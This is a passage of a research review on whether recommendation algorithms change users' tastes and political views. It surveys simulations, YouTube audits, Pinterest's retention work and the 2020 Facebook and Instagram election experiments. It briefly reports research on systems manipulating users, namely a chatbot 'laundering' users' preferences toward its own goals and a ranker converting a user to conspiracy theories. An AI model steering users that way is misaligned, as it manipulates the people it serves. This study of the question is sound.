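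Later models let users resist. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), simulated users who kept clicking at a steady rate drifted furthest from their original opinion, while users who clicked less and less returned to it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extended the idea to users who also influence each other in a social network. Again, users could limit the drift by ignoring some recommendations, but they then saw less that they might enjoy. Resisting depends on people noticing that their tastes are changing, which is hard when the change is gradual.

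Personalized chatbots raise the same concern. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system slowly moves a user's wishes toward its own goals while appearing to serve those wishes. The passage gives an argument that this could happen but no test of it.

### Why short-sighted ranking is only a partial fix

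If planning creates the incentive, companies could build rankers that never plan. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how far this would help. In its main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time will always convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper also considers simple cases where a user can change in only one way and can't change back. It proves that a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the average reward afterward is higher than the best possible average without it.

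Shortening the horizon blocks this kind of influence but can encourage another. Clickbait gets clicks now but gradually makes people trust the feed less. A ranker that maximizes the next click keeps showing it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that it reduces engagement later. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also compared eight ways of defining a system's objective when people's preferences can change. Each either rewarded influence that users might not want or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing.

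It's also hard to be sure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested a learner that gave future rewards zero weight and had no outer layer of selection, but it still cooperated persistently in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperating tended to coincide with the good results of having cooperated before.

### Reinforcement learning in deployed recommenders

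Some companies do use reinforcement learning in recommendation. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that led to significant gains in real products, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point to a platform for it that Facebook published in 2018. But *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving an industrial recommender from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning as costly and risky. Its system starts from the existing model, which looks one step ahead, and stays close to that model's behaviour for safety. It also optimizes results within a single session, which is probably too short to change someone's politics for profit.

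The simplest reply to Russell is that most rankers, like X's, learn only to predict near-term actions, so a post doesn't score higher for making the user easier to please next month. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper about Pinterest, likewise notes that many existing methods prioritize immediate clicks and saves over long-term retention (whether people keep coming back).

### Audits of YouTube

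People have accused YouTube's recommender of changing its users more often than any other. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces the accusation to Zeynep Tufekci's 2018 argument that YouTube promoted ever more extreme videos to hold attention, and to Kevin Roose's 2019 account of one user's drift into the alt-right. Audits soon produced conflicting results. One found that recommendations could lead users along paths to extremist channels, while another found that the algorithm favoured mainstream media over fringe content.

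These studies couldn't easily separate the recommender's pull from users' own choices, because someone who watches far-right videos may have gone looking for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories, most of them containing far-right videos, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had identical information about all four. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. Another always took the top sidebar recommendation, a third picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

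On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. It didn't grow or shrink over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations became steadily more extreme. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered longer on the homepage.

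This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender wasn't pushing partisan viewers toward more extreme videos in 2021 and 2022. It doesn't cover the period before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm, and it can't fully settle Russell's argument. An automated account has no tastes to change, since it watches whatever its rule selects, so the audit measures only which way recommendations lean for a given history. Years of earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes of the people whose histories the accounts copied, and the audit would count those tastes as the users' own.

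In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) audited YouTube in France using accounts with no history. They ran more than 12,000 sessions between January and April 2022, during the presidential campaign. Each session began with a random video from YouTube's national news section and continued through four more by autoplay. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible among the political recommendations, and press and radio outlets were marginal compared with YouTube's own creators. This pattern persisted in the later steps of each session. Since the accounts had expressed no preferences, the pattern can't come from the individual viewer.

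The skew toward extreme politicians may still come from viewers in general. Those politicians may have posted more videos or attracted more views, and the audit has no alternative ranking to compare against. Its results are also compatible with the American ones, because a recommender can favor extreme politicians with new users and still offer committed partisans something milder than they would pick for themselves.

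Neither audit tests whether real people change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, with nearly 9,000 participants on a site they built to resemble YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some were recommended mostly videos with the same slant as the one they had just watched, and others were recommended an even mix.

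In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site, and Liu and colleagues say their design doesn't address long-term exposure or people who are especially susceptible. Their survey measured opinions, but a ranker could increase engagement by changing what people like to click on without changing their opinions.

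### Selection without planning

A company can end up favouring rankers that change people even if none of its rankers plans ahead. Suppose a company gives half its users a ranker that shows post A on both visits and the other half a ranker that shows post B on both. After two visits, the ranker showing B has averaged 1.1 clicks per user and the one showing A has averaged 1.0, so the company gives the first ranker to everyone. Neither ranker plans in the way Russell feared, but the test ran long enough for changes in users' tastes to affect the count. If the company had stopped the test after the first visit, it would have kept the ranker that shows A.

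Pinterest is an example of how companies now pursue retention. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning remains difficult to deploy, partly because it needs so much data and must choose among so many items. They looked instead for early signs that people would come back. Among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they asked which behaviour predicted a rise to at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% made that jump. The researchers' model distinguished them from the rest only moderately well. Given one person who made the jump and one who didn't, it gave the first a higher score 65% to 70% of the time.

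Users who saved posts and explored related ones in depth were more likely to return, while those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, after controlling for how much each person had seen. Wang and colleagues turned such signals into rewards. A post now earns credit for what the user saves or downloads later in the session, and loses credit if the user clicks on it and leaves within a second. These rewards raised engagement and retention in A/B tests, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search, related posts and notifications.

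These rewards weaken the argument that rankers optimize only for the next action. Pinterest's ranker predicts near-term behaviour, but engineers chose that behaviour because it predicts whether people return, and then kept the version of the ranker that did best on retention. This process doesn't distinguish a ranker that serves existing tastes better from one that creates tastes that bring people back.

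This selection is probably much weaker in practice than in the simulations. Krueger and colleagues found that its effect was stronger with more learners and more frequent rounds, whereas a company compares a few versions of a ranker over days or weeks. A change in taste that takes a year to improve a ranker's results would hardly show up in a month-long test. Selecting for retention also favours some things users want, such as less clickbait, and penalizes a ranker that drives away people who are hard to predict. Still, companies run these tests constantly, and small gains can add up in a direction nobody chose.

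A company could check whether its ranker changes users' tastes by keeping a random group on an older ranker for a year or more, then showing everyone the same mix of posts and comparing what they click on. Any difference in taste between the groups would be due to the ranker. Carroll and colleagues' method would be an easier first check, since it uses records of past clicks to predict how a new ranker would change people's tastes before anyone deploys it. So far they have tested it only on simulated users.

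## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Outside researchers have limited ways to test a feed. The browser extension that Stray and colleagues used, for instance, could not change feeds on phones, whereas a platform can change its feed on every device and record everything people then see. Meta let a group of academics run experiments with this level of access around the 2020 US presidential election. Their project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, included five experiments in which the team changed people's feeds, or took them away altogether, and then surveyed their political views. The team published the first three in July 2023, another in May 2024 and the last in July 2026.

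### Who controlled the research

According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta's researchers proposed the study to professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chose 15 more academics to join them. Meta paid for the study. Its employees altered the feeds and worked with the academics on the analysis code, and its software classified posts as political, uncivil or untrustworthy.

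The academics' one condition at the start was that they would publish whatever they found, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks*. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text of each paper, and that Meta could not block publication. The team also preregistered its analyses, filing a plan of the outcomes it would test before it had the data. This makes it harder for researchers to search through hundreds of survey answers for a result they like.

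None of the academics took money for the project, as Meta also stresses in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023). But Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) disclosed in their deactivation paper, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, that nine of the academic authors had other financial ties to Meta, such as consulting work, grants, fees or stock.

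Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers" (quoted in Prithvi Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). He also called the studies rigorous, carefully checked and transparent. He described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future work (cited in Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

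These safeguards make it unlikely that Meta suppressed or distorted the results of the experiments that ran. They did much less to control which experiments ran or to catch errors in Meta's classifiers, which outsiders could not rebuild.

### How the feed experiments worked

Four of the five experiments left people on the platform and changed their feeds for about three months. Meta recruited participants by putting an invitation at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. Those who consented agreed to answer up to five surveys and to let the researchers record what they saw. Iyer reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, consented.

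Nyhan and colleagues give the fullest timetable. Participants answered two surveys before their feeds changed on September 24 and one in October. Surveys measuring the results ran on November 4–18, just after the election, and on December 9–23, both while the altered feeds were still running. The answers reflect roughly six to thirteen weeks with a different feed. Under a stopping rule borrowed from clinical trials, the researchers would have ended the experiment before the election if it had affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

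People who volunteer for such a study differ from those who don't. In the experiment on like-minded sources, 54% of participants leaned Democratic, half had a college degree, and participants used Facebook more than the typical user. The team therefore calculated two averages. The first counts every participant equally and describes the people in the study. The second estimates the effect on Facebook users in general by giving more weight to participants who resemble users who were underrepresented in the study. This weighted average is the more interesting of the two, but it has a wider margin of error because it depends heavily on a smaller number of people.

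### A chronological feed

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of the ranker, which replaced it with a chronological feed for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. The researchers expected this to reduce both issue and affective polarization.

People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram, and they liked, commented and reshared less. Some of that time went to competitors. Over the whole study, they spent 36% more time on TikTok (about two extra hours) and 20% more on YouTube (more than five and a half extra hours).

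Some summaries, including Iyer's primer, wrongly put the fall in time at 73%. The primer's entry on the reshares experiment gives the origin of the number. People in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who uses it at least once a month. The figure describes how heavily the volunteers used Facebook, not the effect of the chronological feed.

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half. Political content increased on both platforms. The fall in incivility fits Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, which found that the ranker favoured hostile tweets. Untrustworthy content probably rose because Facebook's ranker also demoted sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods, and the chronological feed did not.

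The chronological feed was also slightly less partisan. Like-minded sources (friends, Pages and groups whose predicted politics match the user's) supplied 48.1% of what people saw on Facebook, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources with opposing politics also supplied less, 18.7% compared with 20.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose.

Guess and colleagues, however, found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or reported turnout. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, an independent evaluation of the project, put the effect on affective polarization below 0.03 SD in each of the three Facebook feed experiments published in 2023. On a thermometer gap with an SD of 30 points, like the one in the earlier hypothetical example, this is less than one point.

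### Removing reshares

Facebook's own data scientists had blamed reshared posts for much of the misinformation and violent content on the platform. For the second experiment, reported in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts, whether from friends, groups or Pages, from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months.

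Time on the platform fell by only about 5%, and people did not move to other apps in significant numbers. The content of the feed changed more. Posts from friends fell by ten percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from groups rose by eight and posts from Pages by two. Political news fell from 6.2% of what people saw to 2.5%. Iyer's primer gives those two figures for untrustworthy sources, but the share from those sources fell by less than one percentage point. Participants clicked less on posts overall and on links to news sites with strongly partisan audiences.

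Neither measure of polarization changed, although the researchers had expected polarization and knowledge of the campaign to fall. Trust in the media, confidence in political institutions, belief that the election was legitimate and support for political violence also did not change.

Participants' scores on questions about recent news fell by about 0.07 SD (margin of error 0.04 to 0.10). After weighting the sample to represent Facebook users in general, the estimated decrease is 0.05 SD, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.10. Guess and colleagues therefore call the decrease clear within their sample but uncertain beyond it.

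The loss is easy to explain, since reshares had carried more than half of the political news in people's feeds. A platform can cut reshares to reduce misinformation, but most of the political news that disappears with them comes from ordinary outlets, and people don't seem to replace it elsewhere. Facebook's later attempts to show less politics had a similar problem.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

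Many people worry that feeds are echo chambers, in which users mostly hear from those who agree with them. Nyhan and colleagues began by measuring how far this was true. A Meta classifier scored each adult American user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). Each Page or group had the average score of its audience. The researchers counted any source at 0.4 or below as liberal and any at 0.6 or above as conservative.

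For the median user in the summer of 2020, 50.4% of posts came from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting sources, meaning those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from their own side. Most of these posts were not about politics, which made up 6.9% of the median user's feed. A like-minded source is often someone, such as a relative, who shares the user's politics but posts about other subjects.

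The experiment had 23,377 participants, half of them controls. For the other half, Facebook demoted everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, political or not. The researchers made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some people with an almost empty feed. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what the treated group saw to 36.2%, a change of 0.77 SD. A fault on Meta's servers briefly weakened the treatment on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day.

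The average person in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person with the altered feed saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the lost share went to sources with no clear leaning, which rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, while cross-cutting sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Facebook can only show posts from a person's network, and most people don't have many friends or groups on the other political side.

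Uncivil posts also fell slightly, from 3.15% of views to 2.81%, and posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Time spent on Facebook didn't change significantly.

People's behaviour partly offset the change. They interacted less with like-minded sources overall because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to interact with each one they saw. They also saw more cross-cutting posts but were less likely to respond to each. An engagement ranker that learned from this behaviour would tend to show more like-minded posts again.

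The surveys covered eight main attitudes:

- affective polarization
- how extreme people's ideology was
- how consistently they took their side's positions on issues
- how consistently they viewed social groups in line with their side
- how consistently they voted for and rated candidates in line with their side
- beliefs about misconduct and outcomes in the election
- views of the electoral system
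- respect for election norms

Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the data rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD on each of them. The eighth, on votes and views of candidates, was less precise, at 0.056 SD with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.111. If that effect is real, it goes in the wrong direction, since a higher score means people aligned more consistently with their own side. It was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes, so chance is the more likely explanation. The researchers state their overall limit as ±0.12 SD, rather than something smaller, because of this estimate.

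An average effect near zero could hide opposite effects on different people, for instance if the change calmed moderates and annoyed partisans. To check for this, Nyhan and colleagues divided participants by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy and how much political or like-minded content they had seen before, and estimated 272 separate effects. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results for 18 secondary outcomes were the same, with a looser limit of ±0.18 SD. There was also no sign that people replaced what they had lost with like-minded news from outside Facebook, though this evidence is self-reported.

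This is the most informative of the feed experiments on echo chambers, because the researchers greatly reduced the like-minded content that people worry about and measured many attitudes with narrow margins of error. For ethical reasons, they did not test increasing it. They point out that adding more like-minded content might polarize people even if removing some doesn't make them less polarized.

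### Removing untrustworthy sources

The fourth experiment targeted misinformation. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, counted a Page, group, account or website as untrustworthy if fact-checking organizations working with Meta had caught it publishing misinformation at least twice.

The researchers first measured how much content from untrustworthy sources reached 231 million adult American accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. For the median user, it made up 1.1% of posts on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But about 53 million Facebook accounts, 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of it. Among the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, more than five million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts that came from Pages and groups.

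The experiment removed untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of its nearly 16,000 consenting users for three months around the election. Exposure to these sources through the feed fell by about 70% on both platforms. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the ten outcomes they compared on each platform, which included belief in specific false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media.

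Removing misinformation should have mattered most for the small group of users who saw most of it. The experiment found no change in them either, but because there were fewer of them, the margin of error is wider and a modest effect could have gone undetected.

For other users, the null result is less surprising because the experiment removed so few posts. Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calculates that it removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and 12 of roughly 1,050 on Instagram. Most people would not notice the loss of one post in eighty, and it would have been strange if it had changed how they felt about the other party.

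The definition also counted a source as trustworthy if it had escaped the fact-checkers, so the claim that untrustworthy content is rare means only that content from known repeat offenders is rare. Rizoiu gives the example of COVID vaccines, where misleading posts that nobody had flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the posts that fact-checkers caught. The experiment does not show what would happen if a platform removed such unflagged content, which no platform yet knows how to identify reliably.

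The experiment would be hard to repeat in the United States because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025 and so no longer has the list of repeat offenders that the experiment used.

### Paying people to leave

The first four experiments changed the feeds of people who kept using the platforms. The fifth was a deactivation experiment, which paid randomly chosen users to leave Facebook or Instagram for a time. It therefore measured the combined effect of everything on the platform, including the ranker, friends, groups and advertisements.

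Allcott and colleagues recruited people willing to deactivate their accounts for six weeks in exchange for $150. They kept those who had used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day, which left 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They assigned 27% of each group to stay off until after election day. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay off for one week and then returned. Both groups were paid to leave, so the main difference between them was whether they were off the platform for the following five weeks.

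On a typical day in those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the people who were supposed to be off the platform used it anyway, compared with about 90% before the experiment. To adjust for this, the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups, so their estimates describe how actually leaving the platform affects people who would leave for $150.

Control group members who let the researchers track their phones spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app, so leaving Facebook freed about that much time. Roughly a quarter of it went to other apps, mostly YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, and only about a minute a day went to news apps. People who left Instagram spent more than half of the 16 minutes a day they freed on other social media apps. Both groups said they got slightly less political information from television and online news than the control group did, possibly because Facebook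 and Instagram had been sending people to those outlets.

#### Polarization and trust in the election

The researchers preregistered eight main outcomes for each platform. For both platforms, the results rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction on belief that the election was legitimate and on issue polarization, an index of eight opinions on subjects such as immigration, policing and mask rules. The deactivation ended the day after the vote, so the legitimacy result does not cover most of the "Stop the Steal" campaign, much of which took place on social media.

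Affective polarization came closer to showing a statistically significant change. Leaving Facebook lowered it by an estimated 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.030. The confidence interval for Facebook runs from a fall of 0.062 to almost exactly zero. That result is just significant on its own, but not after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers estimate that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.021 SD a year over the long run, so five weeks without Facebook would have reversed about a year and a half of that rise if the 0.031 estimate is right. The ends of the interval correspond to no reversal and a reversal of about three years.

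#### A possible effect on votes

Allcott and colleagues measured the effect on the presidential vote by coding a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. People who left Facebook scored 0.026 lower on average. Switching from Trump to Biden lowers a person's score by two points, so 1.3 such switches per hundred participants would produce the difference. This corresponds to a drop of 1.16 percentage points in Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants, which would matter in a close election.

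Whether to believe the vote result depends partly on how we account for the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if there is no effect, and researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05. The study tested eight outcomes on two platforms, so even if there were no effects, nearly one of the 16 p-values would fall below 0.05 on average. Allcott and colleagues therefore committed in advance to a stricter measure, the q-value, which estimates what proportion of the results accepted at a given cutoff would be false positives. The vote result had a p-value of 0.015 but a q-value of 0.076, above their cutoff of 0.05, so by their own rule it does not count as a finding.

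Other evidence from the same experiment is mixed. About a fifth of the control group said they had voted differently from how they had planned to in September, so some votes were open to change. Leaving Facebook also moved several related outcomes in the same direction, including pro-Republican feeling and votes for Republicans in state elections, but none of these changes was significant. However, people's opinion of Trump barely changed. Based on how closely opinion and vote are linked, the researchers calculate that the change in favourability should have lowered the vote measure by about 0.008, less than a third of the drop they saw. For the full drop to be real, people would have to have changed their votes without much change in their opinion of the candidates.

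That is possible if leaving Facebook mainly affected who voted. Estimated turnout fell slightly among Republicans and rose slightly among Democrats, but these changes were also not significant. A small effect on the vote is plausible but unproven, and it would apply to people willing to leave Facebook for $150, who are not a cross-section of voters. If the effect is real, the cause could be the Trump campaign's advertising, which a separate experiment within the project examined, or ordinary posts that favoured Trump on balance. A deactivation experiment can't separate the ranker's contribution from that of the ads or the posts.

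#### Knowledge and participation

The clearest effects were on political participation. Leaving Facebook reduced an index of participation by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD. Most of the drop came from posting about politics and signing petitions online, which are harder to do without an account. Voter turnout didn't change, in either participants' own reports or the official records matched to them.

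People who left Facebook also scored about 0.10 SD lower on a test of news knowledge. They were less likely, for example, to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court or that the authorities had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. For comparison, college graduates in the control group scored 0.54 SD higher on the test than people without a degree.

They may also have become better at rejecting false claims that were circulating online. Their score on telling true statements from false ones rose by 0.042 SD. The increase was not statistically significant after correction, but it came entirely from the false statements, such as the claim that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. Facebook seems to have informed its users more about the news and, less certainly, misled them slightly more. These effects offset each other, so the combined index of knowledge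 hardly moved, and someone reading only the index would conclude that the platform had no effect on what people knew.

#### The 2018 experiment

Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, the economists who led this work, had run a similar experiment with Braghieri and Eichmeyer before the 2018 midterm elections. They recruited 2,897 Facebook users and paid a random group to leave the platform for a month. Leaving did reduce polarization that time, lowering an overall index by about 0.16 SD. Issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD, which was statistically significant, and affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not. As in 2020, people who left became less informed about the news.

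The two results on issue polarization are hard to reconcile as estimates of the same effect, since 0.10 SD is far outside the ±0.04 SD range consistent with the 2020 data. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the election may explain the difference. In the autumn of 2020, Americans heard about the presidential race from many sources, and leaving Facebook removed only one of them. In a midterm year, with less political news, a feed could have supplied a larger share of what people heard. They also note that the two surveys asked about different issues.

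Chance could also explain the difference. The 2018 study had far fewer participants, and when a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too high, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance. The 2020 study deserves more weight on size alone. But if the election made feeds matter less in 2020, the 2018 result is a better guide to ordinary times. A deactivation experiment as large as the one in 2020, run in a year without a national election, would help decide between these explanations.

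### Exposure moved and attitudes mostly did not

| Experiment | Participants | What changed on the platform | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users | Time down 21% on Facebook, 11% on Instagram; on Facebook, untrustworthy content up by over two thirds and uncivil content down by almost half | No detectable change; under 0.03 SD on affective polarization (Facebook) |
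| Reshares removed | Facebook users | Time down 5%; political news down from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed | No detectable change; under 0.03 SD on affective polarization |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 23,377 Facebook users | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | Eight measures unmoved; effects beyond ±0.12 SD ruled out |
| Untrustworthy sources removed | Nearly 16,000 Facebook and Instagram users | Exposure to these sources down about 70% | No measurable effect on ten outcomes per platform |
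| Accounts deactivated | 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users | Daily use down about 83% | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD on issue polarization ruled out; possible fall in Trump votes |

The contrast is clearest in the like-minded experiment, which measured exposure and affective polarization in the same people. Their exposure to their own side changed by 0.77 SD, but their affective polarization didn't measurably change. The ranker, or whoever adjusts it, strongly affects what people see and how long they stay.

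Any effects on political opinions and attitudes were too small to detect over three months, in one country, during one election. These results don't support the stronger conclusion of Magdalena Wojcieszak, a member of the team, who says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that changes to the algorithms "do not influence users' political opinions and attitudes". Researchers still disagree about what the results rule out, partly because Meta changed the control group's feed with emergency measures around the vote.

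The five results are also less independent than they look. In each of the three Facebook experiments from 2023, the control group saw exactly 53.7% like-minded and 20.7% cross-cutting content, which suggests that all three used the same control group. A chance imbalance in that group, such as too many unusually calm partisans, would affect all three comparisons in the same way. With thousands of people in the group, any such imbalance is probably small, but three null results that share a control group are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

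The experiments changed people's knowledge more than their political attitudes. Removing reshares and leaving Facebook reduced knowledge of the news by about 0.07 and 0.10 SD respectively, which is more than any reliable effect on polarization in the five experiments. Knowledge is a kind of belief, so feeds did affect beliefs. People can easily miss the news that a new justice has joined the Supreme Court if nobody shows it to them, but their opinion of the Republican Party doesn't depend on this week's feed in the same way, because they already held it before they opened the app.

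## What the null results can and cannot rule out

The 2020 experiments compared groups of Americans who had different feeds during one election campaign. Meta and many journalists have used the results to answer the much larger question of whether social media has made politics more hostile. How well the results answer it depends on what the control group saw, how much the researchers changed, and whether an effect on a whole society would show up as a difference between people within it.

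### Meta changed the ordinary feed

The researchers needed a control group with Facebook's ordinary feed. But from about the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to that feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group therefore used this altered feed for the later part of the experiment.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated how much this mattered. They used a separate Meta dataset that counts how often Facebook users viewed links to news articles, and sorted more than a thousand outlets by accuracy ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was around 24% lower. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

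Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency measures, which covered a little over half of the 13-week experiment, could explain part of that gap. If they caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, a rough calculation puts the gap without them at about 32%. Even if they had applied from the first day, the gap without them would still have been 22%. Facebook's normal ranker probably showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggested.

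The true figure could be higher or lower. Bagchi and colleagues counted only links to news, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with two or more reports against it. False claims about the election probably surged after the vote, so the measures may have removed more than the 24% drop implies. Meta has not published when most of the 63 measures began or what each one did.

The change in the control group's feed mainly limits how far the results generalize, though Bagchi and colleagues argue that it affects the study's validity. Users were still assigned to feeds at random, so the experiment gives a sound estimate of the effect of replacing Facebook's autumn 2020 ranker with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results, but their readers could not have known that the ranker changed partway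 through. *Science*, which had published the paper, ran the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal summary in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Thorp, the editor in chief, wanted anyone reading the paper to know of the concerns before the next election. Meta said it had told the researchers about its actions at the time.

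The measures may also have hidden a small effect on attitudes. The chronological feed contained fewer insults but more untrustworthy content, which could have pushed hostility in opposite directions. In an ordinary month, the gap in untrustworthy content would have been smaller, and the chronological feed might have led to slightly less hostility than the algorithmic one. However, the experiment that removed most untrustworthy sources found no change in attitudes, although, as Rizoiu notes in a UTS article, it too ran after the measures had already reduced such content. The deactivation experiment is the best check, because it ended the day after the vote and so barely overlapped with the measures. It also found little effect on polarization.

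By the spring of 2020, Facebook had also begun to weaken the reshare incentives on civic posts, so none of the experiments tested the ranker that had alarmed its data scientists in 2018.

Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company that knows it is under study could improve its feed during the study. The academics had to register their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Nothing suggests that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees said the company later dropped the measures to help growth.

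### Small changes, short periods and volunteers

The experiment on like-minded sources changed people's feeds the most. The average participant saw 51 fewer posts a day from like-minded friends, Pages and groups. Since politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, perhaps three or four of those 51 posts were political. Someone who expects political posts to polarize people could reasonably say that the experiment removed very few of them.

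The deactivation experiment answers most of this objection. People who left Facebook gave up everything on it, and their opinions on issues stayed within 0.04 SD of the control group's, so a small dose can't be the whole reason for the null results. Short duration is harder to rule out as an explanation because no experiment in the project lasted longer than about three months.

In *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023), Neil Malhotra, a lead author on two of the papers, attributes the results to attitudes being "very sticky" and slow to change. He also notes that people who find their feed dull go elsewhere, perhaps to cable television or other internet forums that are just as partisan. Stickiness is a good explanation of why three months changed so little. It is also a reason not to extrapolate to ten years, because a short test would not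 detect an influence that works slowly. Malhotra doesn't extrapolate, and says the results do not mean that social media never created polarization in the past.

The studies' timing also makes the null results harder to interpret. Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that an election campaign is probably when researchers are least likely to find a fall in polarization. Ideally, he would have had the studies start nearly two years earlier and change some people's feeds early and others' late, to separate the feed's effect from the campaign's. But the chance to work with Meta came only in the spring of 2020, and the team had to rush to design and register its studies before the autumn.

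Relying on volunteers is a smaller problem. Weighting the sample corrects only for traits the researchers measured, such as party, and not for others, such as willingness to be watched. But the volunteers used Facebook far more than most people, so changing their feeds should have affected them more.

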